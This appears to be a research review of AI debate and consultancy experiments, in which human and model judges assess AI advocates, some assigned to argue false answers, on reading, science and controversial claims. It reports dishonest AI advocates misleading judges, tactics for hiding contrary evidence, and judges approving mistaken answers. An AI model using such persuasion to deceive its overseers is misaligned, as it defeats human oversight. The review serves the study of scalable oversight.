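In consultancy, judges' accuracy depended on whether the consultant was honest. When human consultants were dishonest, judges accepted the false answer 40% of the time, which is a₀, the acceptance rate for false answers. If half of the human consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% means that judges accepted about 88% of the true answers. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges accepted 74% of the true answers and 13% of the false ones.

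| Consultant | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Discrimination | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | 48 points | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 61 points | 43.5% |

People were much more persuasive than GPT-4. Judges accepted true answers 14 points more often when a person argued for them, but they also accepted false answers 27 points more often, so they were less accurate overall with people than with GPT-4.

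Surprisingly, judges did better against a dishonest GPT-4 than an honest one. Michael and colleagues think that a judge who catches the model in a clumsy lie, or gets it to produce good evidence for the other answer, has strong grounds to reject its case. With an honest consultant, the judge finds no lie but may keep suspecting one, and reject a true answer out of caution.

GPT-4's weakness also helps to explain why debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued both sides. In an average round of debate, it used 127 of the 500 characters available for new quotations, while human debaters used 362. Over a third of the text it quoted in debates was repetition. Judges also rated it worse than people at answering its opponent's arguments. An opponent that rarely exposes lies gives judges little protection, and they needed less of it because GPT-4's lies were already easy to catch.

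A reader of the paper asked why human liars succeeded only 40% of the time, when a dishonest consultant could say nothing and leave the judge to guess, and so be wrong half the time. Michael replied that silence would reveal that the consultant was lying. The judge knows which answer the consultant is supposed to defend, and an honest consultant would have good reason to defend it, so the judge would choose the other answer.

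A dishonest consultant therefore has to imitate an honest one by offering quotations and answering questions, any of which may lead to a contradiction. In feedback sessions, participants advised liars to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or to seem cooperative if the judge grew suspicious. Judges accepted fewer false answers than the 50% they would have accepted by tossing a coin, so the conversations gave them some protection even against skilled liars.

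### Stronger AI advocates

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and gave it more help by having it write 16 drafts of each argument and having a model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. The hidden stories again came from QuALITY, and software again checked each quotation against the text. Every session had three rounds and a limit of 900 words in total. Debaters could use 150 words per argument and consultants 300.

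Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges through an annotation company and kept 21 after a trial period. They chose people who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. They did not select for accuracy, because someone supervising an AI on questions with no known answer could not select judges that way. The judges spent four weeks on 47 questions, with no feedback on their answers, and produced 953 verdicts.

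| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate again beat consultancy by ten points among human judges, this time with AI advocates. The evidence was strong when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and weaker when they took part in the conversation (p = 0.048). The 953 verdicts cover only 47 questions, so they are less informative than verdicts on 953 separate questions. The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate run with 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate.

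Even consultancy, which uses a single advocate, raised human accuracy by about 18 points, although the consultant was lying half the time. A one-sided case can still contain useful quotations, and a judge who asks the right question may learn more. Model judges gained only 6 points, so they were much worse than people at learning from one advocate.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 mistaken human verdicts. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't easily tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. In the mistaken debates, the most common fault was the honest advocate's poor choice of quotations (67%). Often the story contained a line that would have settled the question, but the honest model didn't use it.

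Judges also differed more from one another in consultancy than in debate, mainly because some were much easier for a dishonest consultant to fool. A developer who uses consultancy therefore depends more on finding judges who are hard to fool.

### How sure the judges were

Debate also made human judges better calibrated in both experiments. In the final verdicts that Michael and colleagues collected, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points for human debate and 17 for human consultancy. With GPT-4 as the advocate, it was 16 for debate and 17 for consultancy. At confidence levels below 90%, judges of human debates were right more often than their stated confidence implied, while judges of human consultancies were right less often. Even after debates, judges who ended at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

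Under the scoring rule, overconfidence can greatly lower a judge's score. Suppose a judge is right 74% of the time, as in the human consultancies, but always claims to be 95% sure. Each correct verdict scores about −0.07 and each mistake about −4.3, for an average of −1.18 before any deduction for extra rounds. A judge who says "50%" at the start and stops there scores −1. Anyone who took the overconfident judge's probabilities literally would therefore be worse off than with no information, even though that judge is right about three times in four.

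Something like this happened in the experiment. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds. With GPT-4, judges averaged −1.20 in debate and −1.16 in consultancy. Only judges of human debates, who averaged −0.89, scored better than they would have by admitting ignorance at once.

The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were, if anything, too cautious after debates. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts on finished debate transcripts, and 94% of those verdicts were right, which leaves an accuracy of about 77% for the rest. At every confidence cut-off that Khan and colleagues tried, the verdicts that met it were more accurate for debate than for consultancy. Model judges were overconfident on the same transcripts.

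The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why only one found overconfidence at the highest confidence levels. Khan and colleagues capped judges' confidence at 95% and always ran three rounds, whereas Michael and colleagues let judges stop as soon as they felt sure.

Asking more people is an alternative to making one person deliberate for longer. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six human verdicts on each debate question, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also improved accuracy in consultancies, but debate remained more accurate. They couldn't tell how much of the gain came from cancelling out judges' mistakes and how much from averaging over good and bad performances by the advocates.

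### Evidence and argument arrive together

In both experiments, the advocates have passages that the judge lacks. A debate might therefore help because the advocates reason well, or only because they share those passages. Comparing judges who see a debate with judges who get no help can't separate these explanations.

A judge who could read the whole story might not need advocates. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers did about as well on the hard subset of QuALITY as Khan and colleagues' human judges did after a debate. The two studies used different sets of questions, but the readers chose among four answers instead of two, so if anything the comparison favors debate. Debate is meant for problems where the judge can't read everything, and experimenters use short stories in place of such problems only because they need new information to hide from the judge for every question.

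The advocates also had no advantage over the judge except having read the story. They weren't better at reasoning, and the judge could understand the right passage once it was on the screen. Non-experts facing technical questions, such as those in GPQA, often can't understand the relevant evidence even when they see it.

Verified quotations are another advantage that judges may not always have. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest advocate could invent a different story in which the false answer was true, and the judge couldn't tell. Outside reading comprehension, a trusted database, a simulator or an experiment might serve the same purpose. But a model may also rely on information from its training that it can't trace to any source a judge could check.

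Khan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of evidence from that of argument, though only with model judges. GPT-4-Turbo acted as both advocate and judge in three versions of the task. In one the advocates could only quote the story, in another they could only argue, and in the last they could do both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate when arguments were added, and least accurate with arguments alone.

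Khan and colleagues' explanation is that removing free text hurts the dishonest advocate much more than the honest one. An honest advocate can often find a passage that needs almost no explanation. A dishonest advocate has only passages that sound relevant, and needs the surrounding prose to tell the judge what they supposedly mean.

It doesn't follow that human judges would do better without arguments. Khan and colleagues kept both arguments and quotations in their human study because that seemed more natural to read, so they have no matching result for people. The closest result is from Parrish and colleagues, who found that adding arguments to quotations helped human judges little, but didn't find that it harmed them. However, those judges could also skim the story. People may also need an argument to see that a quotation comes from a dream or that the speaker is lying.

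Quotations alone aren't enough either if only one side chooses them. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, but human judges were still less accurate with consultants. Part of debate's benefit may come from having two people with opposite interests choose the evidence. To find out how much, experimenters could show human judges both sides' quotations from a hidden story, with and without the arguments.

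### When the judge can see everything

If debate also improves reasoning, it should help even when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The advocates were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of varying strength. In some tasks, an article was hidden from the judge, as in the earlier experiments. In others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the advocates saw.

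Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task. When the judges couldn't see the article, debate also beat answering unaided for every model judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four judges did best when they could read the article themselves instead of relying on two stronger models to argue about it.

On text-only tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent advantage over the judge answering alone. It made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), did not significantly change the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to follow the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the advocates were no more capable than the judge. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the judges of intermediate ability, are therefore the best guide, and they gained little or nothing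 from debate.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest model judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 on a logic task, the judge made a logical error, although the honest advocate had often already pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. In six of the 12 on common misconceptions, the dishonest advocate exploited an ambiguous question.

Developers train models mainly to answer questions and rarely to weigh two opposing speeches, so practice at judging might raise model judges' scores in debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest trying this next, along with testing human judges, who took no part in their study.

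Ordinary AI systems choose their own answers, so Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at the cases in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen. Model judges found these consultants equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. In this report's terms, pull was high and discrimination was close to zero. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, judges accepted it slightly less often if it was true and much less often if it was false.

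On the hidden-article tasks, judges still reached more accurate verdicts overall with the unopposed consultant, because it was right 88% of the time and a judge could score 88% by always agreeing. Recchia and colleagues' human reviewers faced the same difficulty with GPT-4. But if developers train a model on verdicts from judges who approve its mistakes as readily as its correct answers, they will reinforce the mistakes.

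Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further by letting both advocates say what they believed. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check.

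They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the others said.

| Advocate model and model judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
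|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the judges got much better at identifying wrong solutions. A critic could give them something specific to test, such as an input that made a program fail. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt but remained significant.

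Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed together, the five pairings can't show which condition matters more.

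Michael questioned the use of macro-F1, which can give a judge a higher score just for approving fewer answers. Elasky replied with balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on incorrect ones. Like the accuracy formula for evenly split cases, it depends only on discrimination. The three successful pairings still gained 13 to 14 points on this measure.

Michael also doubted that this was really debate, since nobody had to defend a falsehood and the critic was free to agree. The critic was more like a second examiner than an opponent. In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic ended up within three points of the critic's own score, which suggests that they largely adopted its opinion, though they did some checking. A weak judge can gain a lot by adopting a better-informed critic's opinion, but only if the critic is trying to be right.

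## Judges who already hold a belief, alone and in groups

Most judges in the hidden-story experiments started close to 50%, so the advocates had no earlier belief to overcome. People who rate AI answers often do have one, such as an opinion about vaccines or a half-remembered news story about the subject. More argument may correct a false belief, make the judge surer of it, or lead the judge to abandon a true one.

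Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3, and then reads a debate that a fair reader would count as 2-to-1 evidence for the truth. The odds double to 4 to 3, or 57%, and the judge's verdict changes from wrong to right. Another judge who starts at 20% and reads the same debate ends at 33% and still answers wrongly, despite taking in just as much evidence.

That assumes both judges weigh the debate fairly. A judge who discounts unwelcome arguments may barely change their mind, and one who spends the debate thinking up replies may finish more convinced than before. But someone who has good reason to be 95% sure of a fact should usually keep believing it after reading a clever paragraph against it. To test whether debate helps judges who already hold a belief, experimenters therefore need some who start out right and others who start out wrong.

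### Strong beliefs about COVID-19 and the climate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Each person judged several claims and talked directly with GPT-4o advisers, two in each debate and one in each consultancy.

Debate made the human judges 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did, depending on the subject. On the COVID-19 claims, the advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. Overall, human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates.

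Debate may have helped sceptics as much as it helped judges who already accepted the mainstream view. These figures compare debate with consultancy, so a bad result in consultancy makes debate look better. Mainstream judges had lower odds of being right than sceptics in consultancy (an odds ratio of 0.70) and about the same odds in debate (1.10). Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference between the two ratios (p = 0.13).

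If mainstream judges really did worse with a single adviser, it may be because more of them started with the right answer. An adviser who argues for the wrong answer can only make those judges less accurate.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score. For each verdict, write the judge's confidence as a number c between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

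Brier score = average of (c − y)².

Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1, but it has no limit under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used.

The human judges' average score, where lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. A judge who answered 50% on every claim would score 0.25. Both groups started slightly worse than that, but the debate group finished slightly better and the consultancy group much worse. The consultancy group's final score is about what a judge would get by always claiming to be 90% sure and being right six times in ten (0.33).

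The advisers mostly argued from evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories. Two language models labelled the transcripts and agreed that about two thirds of debates included evidence against the other side, compared with roughly half of consultancies. Consultants defending a false answer urged people to think critically slightly more often than honest consultants did, so such appeals did not indicate honesty.

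In a second study, language models judged COVID-19 claims while playing people with the human participants' demographics and beliefs. These models were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the advisers knew the judge's persona. GPT-4o judging without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as people. The models with personas were more accurate than the people they imitated, but after a debate each model agreed with its matching person on only about two thirds of the claims, where chance would give half.

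### Weaker beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects that, unlike COVID-19, few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then answered a more specific question on the same subject. The general belief and the specific answer were both true or both false about two thirds of the time, so the general belief mattered but didn't determine the specific answer.

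Claude Opus 4.5 played all the advocates. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read a whole debate in a few minutes. The advocates had no hidden text to quote, and the judges were not allowed to look anything up.

| Human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief (47 people) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief (45 people) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
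| Consultancy, true general belief (48 people) | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false general belief (32 people) | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Both belief groups became more accurate after debate, raising overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Both became slightly less accurate after consultancy. The changes within each group were not statistically significant on their own.

The starting points complicate this comparison. People who later read a debate began well below chance, so they had more mistakes to correct, and their accuracy could have risen even if the debate had only confused them into guessing again. Confusion alone, though, would have made people with right answers switch as often as people with wrong ones. In debate, 35% of the people who began wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who began right. In consultancy the rates were 41% and 44%, so people were about as likely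 to switch whether they began wrong or right.

The final accuracies are less impressive. Debate judges finished nine points more accurate than consultancy judges, but with groups this small, a rough 95% interval runs from 6 points behind to 24 ahead. Even after debate, 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The evidence for a difference in improvement between the two conditions is stronger, at about 19 points with a rough interval from 2 to 36.

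Debate did better here even though its judges only read a finished transcript, while judges in consultancy could question the advocate.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. Some are open to dispute. For example, they count the general belief that nobody has yet 3D-printed human organs as false, but whether that is right depends on what counts as an organ.

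Confidence also rose after debate, from 58 to 68, though by less than after consultancy. After debate, at least, more confident verdicts were still more likely to be right. In a larger pool of human judges who had read debates, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of 75 or more. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy by only one more point and left barely a quarter of the verdicts. Judges who had been less confident before the debate also improved by about four points more than the others, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

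### From one question to the next

A correction is more useful if it changes the belief behind the mistake. Suppose someone thinks supersonic passenger travel never got beyond the research stage. A debate about American policy in the 1970s may convince them that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. They should then find it easier to believe that a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight rather than a test flight.

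To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 other people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same subject. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. The second figure was not significantly better than chance (95% interval 49% to 67%). The two questions were different, so some of the change may be because the second was easier.

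They suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because these people ended with almost the same accuracy as those who answered the question they had read about. But the interval for the difference between the two groups ran from about −15 to +13 points, which is consistent with both full transfer and hardly any. Most of the apparent gain came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, while accuracy among those with a true one fell from 73% to 71%.

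### Language models told what to believe

Models already knew most of these facts, so Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold the true general belief and others to hold the false one. The table shows how accurately these model judges answered the specific questions.

| Model judge and set-up | Told the true belief | Told the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |
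| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

In consultancy, Claude's accuracy moved toward 50% whether it started above or below that level. A judge who defers to the advocate will show this pattern, because the advocate is right exactly half the time. Consultancy therefore corrected some false beliefs but overturned a larger number of true ones.

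Debate had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, which became more confident in whichever belief it started with. A debate contains a case for each side, so a biased judge can find support for either belief. Claude moved in the same direction, but the change was too small to be sure of. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead abandoned some of its false beliefs.

GPT-5.2's average accuracy across both groups barely changed, from 51.5% to 52.5%, so experiments that report only average accuracy can miss entrenchment. The human judges who read debates showed no sign of entrenchment, since both belief groups improved. However, these judges had formed their own beliefs, while the models had been instructed to hold theirs.

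The smaller open models were poor judges because their verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Without any implanted belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the case for the true answer came first and 42% when it came second, so we can learn little from its verdicts about how belief and argument interact.

### How a group could do better than its members

When a judge's existing belief leads to errors, an obvious remedy is to ask several judges. They can vote without talking, which helps if their mistakes are independent and most of them are right. They can also discuss the question, which gives someone who knows the answer a chance to convince the rest.

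The psychologist Patrick Laughlin argued that whether one correct member can win over a group depends on whether that member can demonstrate the answer. The group must share a way of reasoning about the problem and have enough information to solve it. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right solution, and the correct member needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. A mathematical puzzle often meets these conditions. On general knowledge questions, a correct member usually needs an ally.

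The difference matters a lot even in a group of three. If the members' first answers are independent, the group's accuracy under three simple rules would be as follows.

| What decides the group's answer | Each member right 40% of the time | Each member right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One correct member is enough | 78% | 94% |
| The majority wins | 35% | 65% |
| One mistaken member is enough | 6% | 22% |

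Discussion can lead a group in which most people are wrong to the right answer if that answer is easy to demonstrate. Otherwise, a majority vote makes such a group even less accurate than its individual members.

### People discussing and people voting

Carro and colleagues tried both with human judges. In the discussion experiment, people read a debate, gave a verdict on their own, and then entered a text chat with other judges. Each chat had two to four judges and a neutral coordinator, and lasted three to ten minutes. Afterwards, everyone gave a final verdict individually. (The reported percentages imply that 127 people took part. With the other experiments that makes 493 human judges in all, slightly fewer than the 507 that Carro and colleagues give.)

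The judges' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, though the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, as about six people had switched to the right answer and seven had switched away from it. If one correct member had been enough to convince a group, accuracy should have passed 85% even in the smallest groups, assuming members' first answers were independent.

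Unsurprisingly, the judges learned little from the chat. They had all read the same debate and couldn't look anything up, so a judge who was right had no way to prove it. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71, perhaps because they treated each other's reactions to the debate as new evidence.

To test voting, Carro and colleagues put existing judges who had read the same debate in different experiments into groups of three and counted each group's majority verdict. Among these 72 artificial groups, the share with a correct majority rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the share of correct group verdicts rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

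These are the largest gains for human judges in the study, but part of their size comes from the arithmetic of voting. If each of three independent voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when individual voters are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time. The individual voters improved by 13 points. If they went from 45% to 58%, say, the formula gives majorities that are right 43% of the time before the debate and 62% after it. That is a gain of 19 points, partly because voting lowered the starting figure.

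The methods barely differ in final accuracy, which is what matters to someone choosing a procedure. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and individuals who had held a discussion were right 62.2% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47 out of 72, too small a difference to show that weighting helps. Voting is more practical because the judges needn't be available at the same time. It also avoids a drawback of discussion, which made judges more confident but no more accurate.

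Pooling verdicts helped the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study more, because voting works better when individual judges are already accurate, and these judges were right 88% of the time on their own.

In another experiment, each of 105 people discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers. The people did not know what kind of partners they had. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% after reading the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, a difference of three people. Their confidence rose again, from 71 to 76. A discussion with two such partners is close to a second short debate, so this is also weak evidence about what a few more exchanges can add.

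### Panels of language models

Carro and colleagues could control a group's make-up more closely with model judges. They built panels of three or seven judges and told some to hold the true belief and the rest the false one, so that the majority outnumbered the minority by one. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels had judges drawn at random from five models.

The models mostly followed the majority. In uniform panels of three, 25% of the judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree on one answer, the figures were 54% and 5%.

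Being right did not protect a minority. The table shows how often model judges in the minority changed their answer.

| Panel of model judges | Told the true belief, gave up the right answer | Told the false belief, adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
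| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, minorities with the right answer gave way more often than minorities with the wrong one, even though they had reported more confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The evidence for that is thin, because in uniform panels of three the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. They also point out that the models may simply have held the false belief more firmly than the true one.

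In mixed panels of seven, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while in uniform panels of the same size it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The contrast was strong in panels of seven but uncertain in panels of three. Variety may have helped because different models make different mistakes. But the mixed panels also started out more accurate, and the false belief had taken hold least in them, so some of their judges may have been returning to what they already knew. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different demographic personas, which could explain the benefit.

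Requiring uniform panels to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. About 4% of panels never agreed, and Carro and colleagues counted these as wrong. These failures could therefore account for most of the five-point drop, leaving a small effect of persuasion.

Confidence was also a less reliable guide to accuracy for these models than for people. After a debate, model judges were more confident in answers that matched the belief they had been given, whether or not that belief was true. So a panel that weighted votes by confidence would give less weight to a judge who had just given up a false belief than to one who still held it.

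### Juries hearing two experts

Discussion might help people more when they have richer material to discuss. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, played a recorded trial to 192 students in 32 six-person mock juries. The plaintiff blamed his cancer on chemicals at work. One expert described a sound study of rats, and the other described a study with no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review. The sound study sometimes supported the plaintiff and sometimes the company. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the sound study.

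Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. These details were about equal for the two experts, so they didn't help jurors tell which study was better. Half of the juries also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weak study.

Discussion helped jurors tell the two experts apart, and it helped more if they had heard the extra cross-examination about the flaws. Before discussion, jurors who had heard it found the experts about equally credible (4.5 each on a six-point scale). Afterwards, they rated the strong expert 5.1 and the weak one 3.5. Among jurors who had heard only about credentials and fees, the strong expert went from slightly behind to 0.4 points ahead.

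The results for verdicts are harder to interpret. Salerno and colleagues combined each juror's verdict and confidence into one score on a 22-point scale. In their statistical model, discussion made jurors more accurate when they had heard about the flaws. When they had not, it seemed to make those who dislike effortful thinking less accurate, though only with marginal significance (p = 0.058). Yet the average score rose by about 1.2 points whether or not jurors had heard about the flaws. The claim that discussion helps only when they have heard about them therefore depends heavily on the model.

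Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. The others agreed on the wrong one or failed to agree within half an hour. Salerno and colleagues classified the jurors' comments about the experts. About 80% concerned the substance of the testimony, and 14% matters such as credentials and fees.

Salerno and colleagues tested whether talk about credentials would distract a jury from the science or help jurors who already favoured the strong expert to persuade the others. The results fitted the second prediction. Juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to credentials were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. This held when the comments came from jurors who already favoured the strong expert, and only in juries that had heard about the flaws in the weak study. Other jurors also rated these speakers as more persuasive. Salerno and colleagues think that an accurate juror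 who adds a simple point about credentials can win over people who were not persuaded by the scientific argument.

If so, the correct members prevailed partly for bad reasons. The strong expert's credentials were no better, so a juror who was wrong could have used the same remarks. This differs from the process Laughlin described, in which people change their minds because they can see that the answer is right. A group swayed by such remarks will be accurate only when its more persuasive members are right.

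The finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it. It comes from 32 juries, the overall link only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and the reported 95% interval includes zero. The jurors also chose what to talk about, so juries in which the accurate side was already winning may have had more time for side issues.

In an unplanned analysis, Salerno and colleagues also found that juries that made more comments were less likely to reach the accurate verdict. The more ordinary explanation is that deadlocked juries kept talking until their half hour ran out and were then counted as having failed, though long discussions may have led some juries astray.

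## More rounds, the judge's questions and the decision to stop

In the first round of a debate, each advocate usually writes without having seen the other's case, so a judge who stops there has read two unanswered arguments. The second round is the first chance for an honest advocate to expose a misleading quotation, and for a dishonest advocate to make a sound one look misleading. Every round also takes the judge's time, so somebody has to decide when another is no longer worth it.

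### A reply to each argument

Adding arguments to quotations had not helped human judges in the single-turn experiment, where they had 90 seconds of access to the story. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether replies would help. They hired ten writers to rebut the arguments from the first experiment. For each judge who chose the answer a writer supported, the writer earned 20 cents if that answer was true and 75 cents if it was false.

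They also hired 32 judges, ran a trial, and kept the 16 who were most accurate once they could read the story. These judges had up to five minutes per verdict, with the story open. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, the judges saw only quotations.

Judges could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than expected, so Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses to raise that threshold to 75% and told the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong. Each cell below gives the percentage at the first verdict, then at the second.

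| What judges saw besides the story | Best to abstain below | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 60% | 74.8 → 74.8 | 17.1 → 17.5 | 8.0 → 7.7 |
| Quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.8 → 72.2 | 20.4 → 20.7 | 6.8 → 7.1 |
| Quotations | 75% | 63.3 → 66.7 | 13.7 → 13.7 | 23.0 → 19.6 |
| Quotations and arguments | 75% | 60.6 → 64.7 | 13.3 → 13.3 | 26.1 → 22.0 |

With the first set of bonuses, judges who read arguments were right slightly less often than those who didn't, and the counter-arguments changed almost nothing. Neither the arguments nor the second verdict had a significant effect on accuracy.

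When judges had more reason to abstain, the small disadvantage of reading arguments disappeared. Excluding abstentions, the accuracy of first verdicts with arguments rose from 78% to 82%, the same as without arguments. With arguments, the share of right verdicts fell by 12 points and the share of wrong ones by 7, compared with 11.5 and 3.4 without arguments. The arguments may therefore have been producing wrong verdicts that judges held only weakly and dropped once mistakes were penalized more heavily. This is a guess based on small differences, and the judges also had more practice by then.

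Under the stricter rule, the second look also turned some abstentions into right answers without adding wrong ones. But this happened with and without the arguments, so extra time or extra quotations are more likely causes than the replies.

After the trial, several judges explained why they had rarely abstained. Some disliked appearing indecisive, and others thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. A developer who wants raters to admit doubt may therefore have to tell them so as well as pay them for it.

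The replies were reasonably good. When the researchers rated a sample out of ten, counter-arguments for true answers averaged 7.9 and those for false answers 7.1, and at least 85% of each kind clearly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. A better explanation for the null result is that judges had little need for the replies. In the trial, the selected judges had typically spent only about two of the five minutes allowed with the story before answering.

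There was also no third round, so the writers of the counter-arguments knew that nobody would answer them. Michael and colleagues think this matters because an advocate who may have to defend a claim later has a reason not to make a false one. If so, the possibility of another round can make earlier speeches more honest even when the judge never asks for that round.

### The price of another round

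In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the story was hidden from the judges, who chose when to stop the debate. Each request to continue took 0.05 off their logarithmic score. Without this penalty, a debate could go on until the advocates had revealed the whole story, and it would no longer test whether a judge can learn from experts.

Suppose that a judge believes one answer with probability q and reports this honestly. Leaving aside the rounds already paid for, the score the judge expects from stopping now is −H(q), where

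H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 at even odds and 0 when the judge is certain. Another round is worth taking only if the judge expects it to reduce H by more than 0.05.

Take a judge who is 80% sure, so that H is 0.72. The judge thinks there is a 75% chance that the next round will raise this to 90%, where H is 0.47, and a 25% chance that it will reveal a problem and lower it to 50%, where H is 1. The expected uncertainty after the round is

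0.75 × 0.47 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.60 bits.

The round is worth 0.12 bits and costs 0.05, so the judge should continue.

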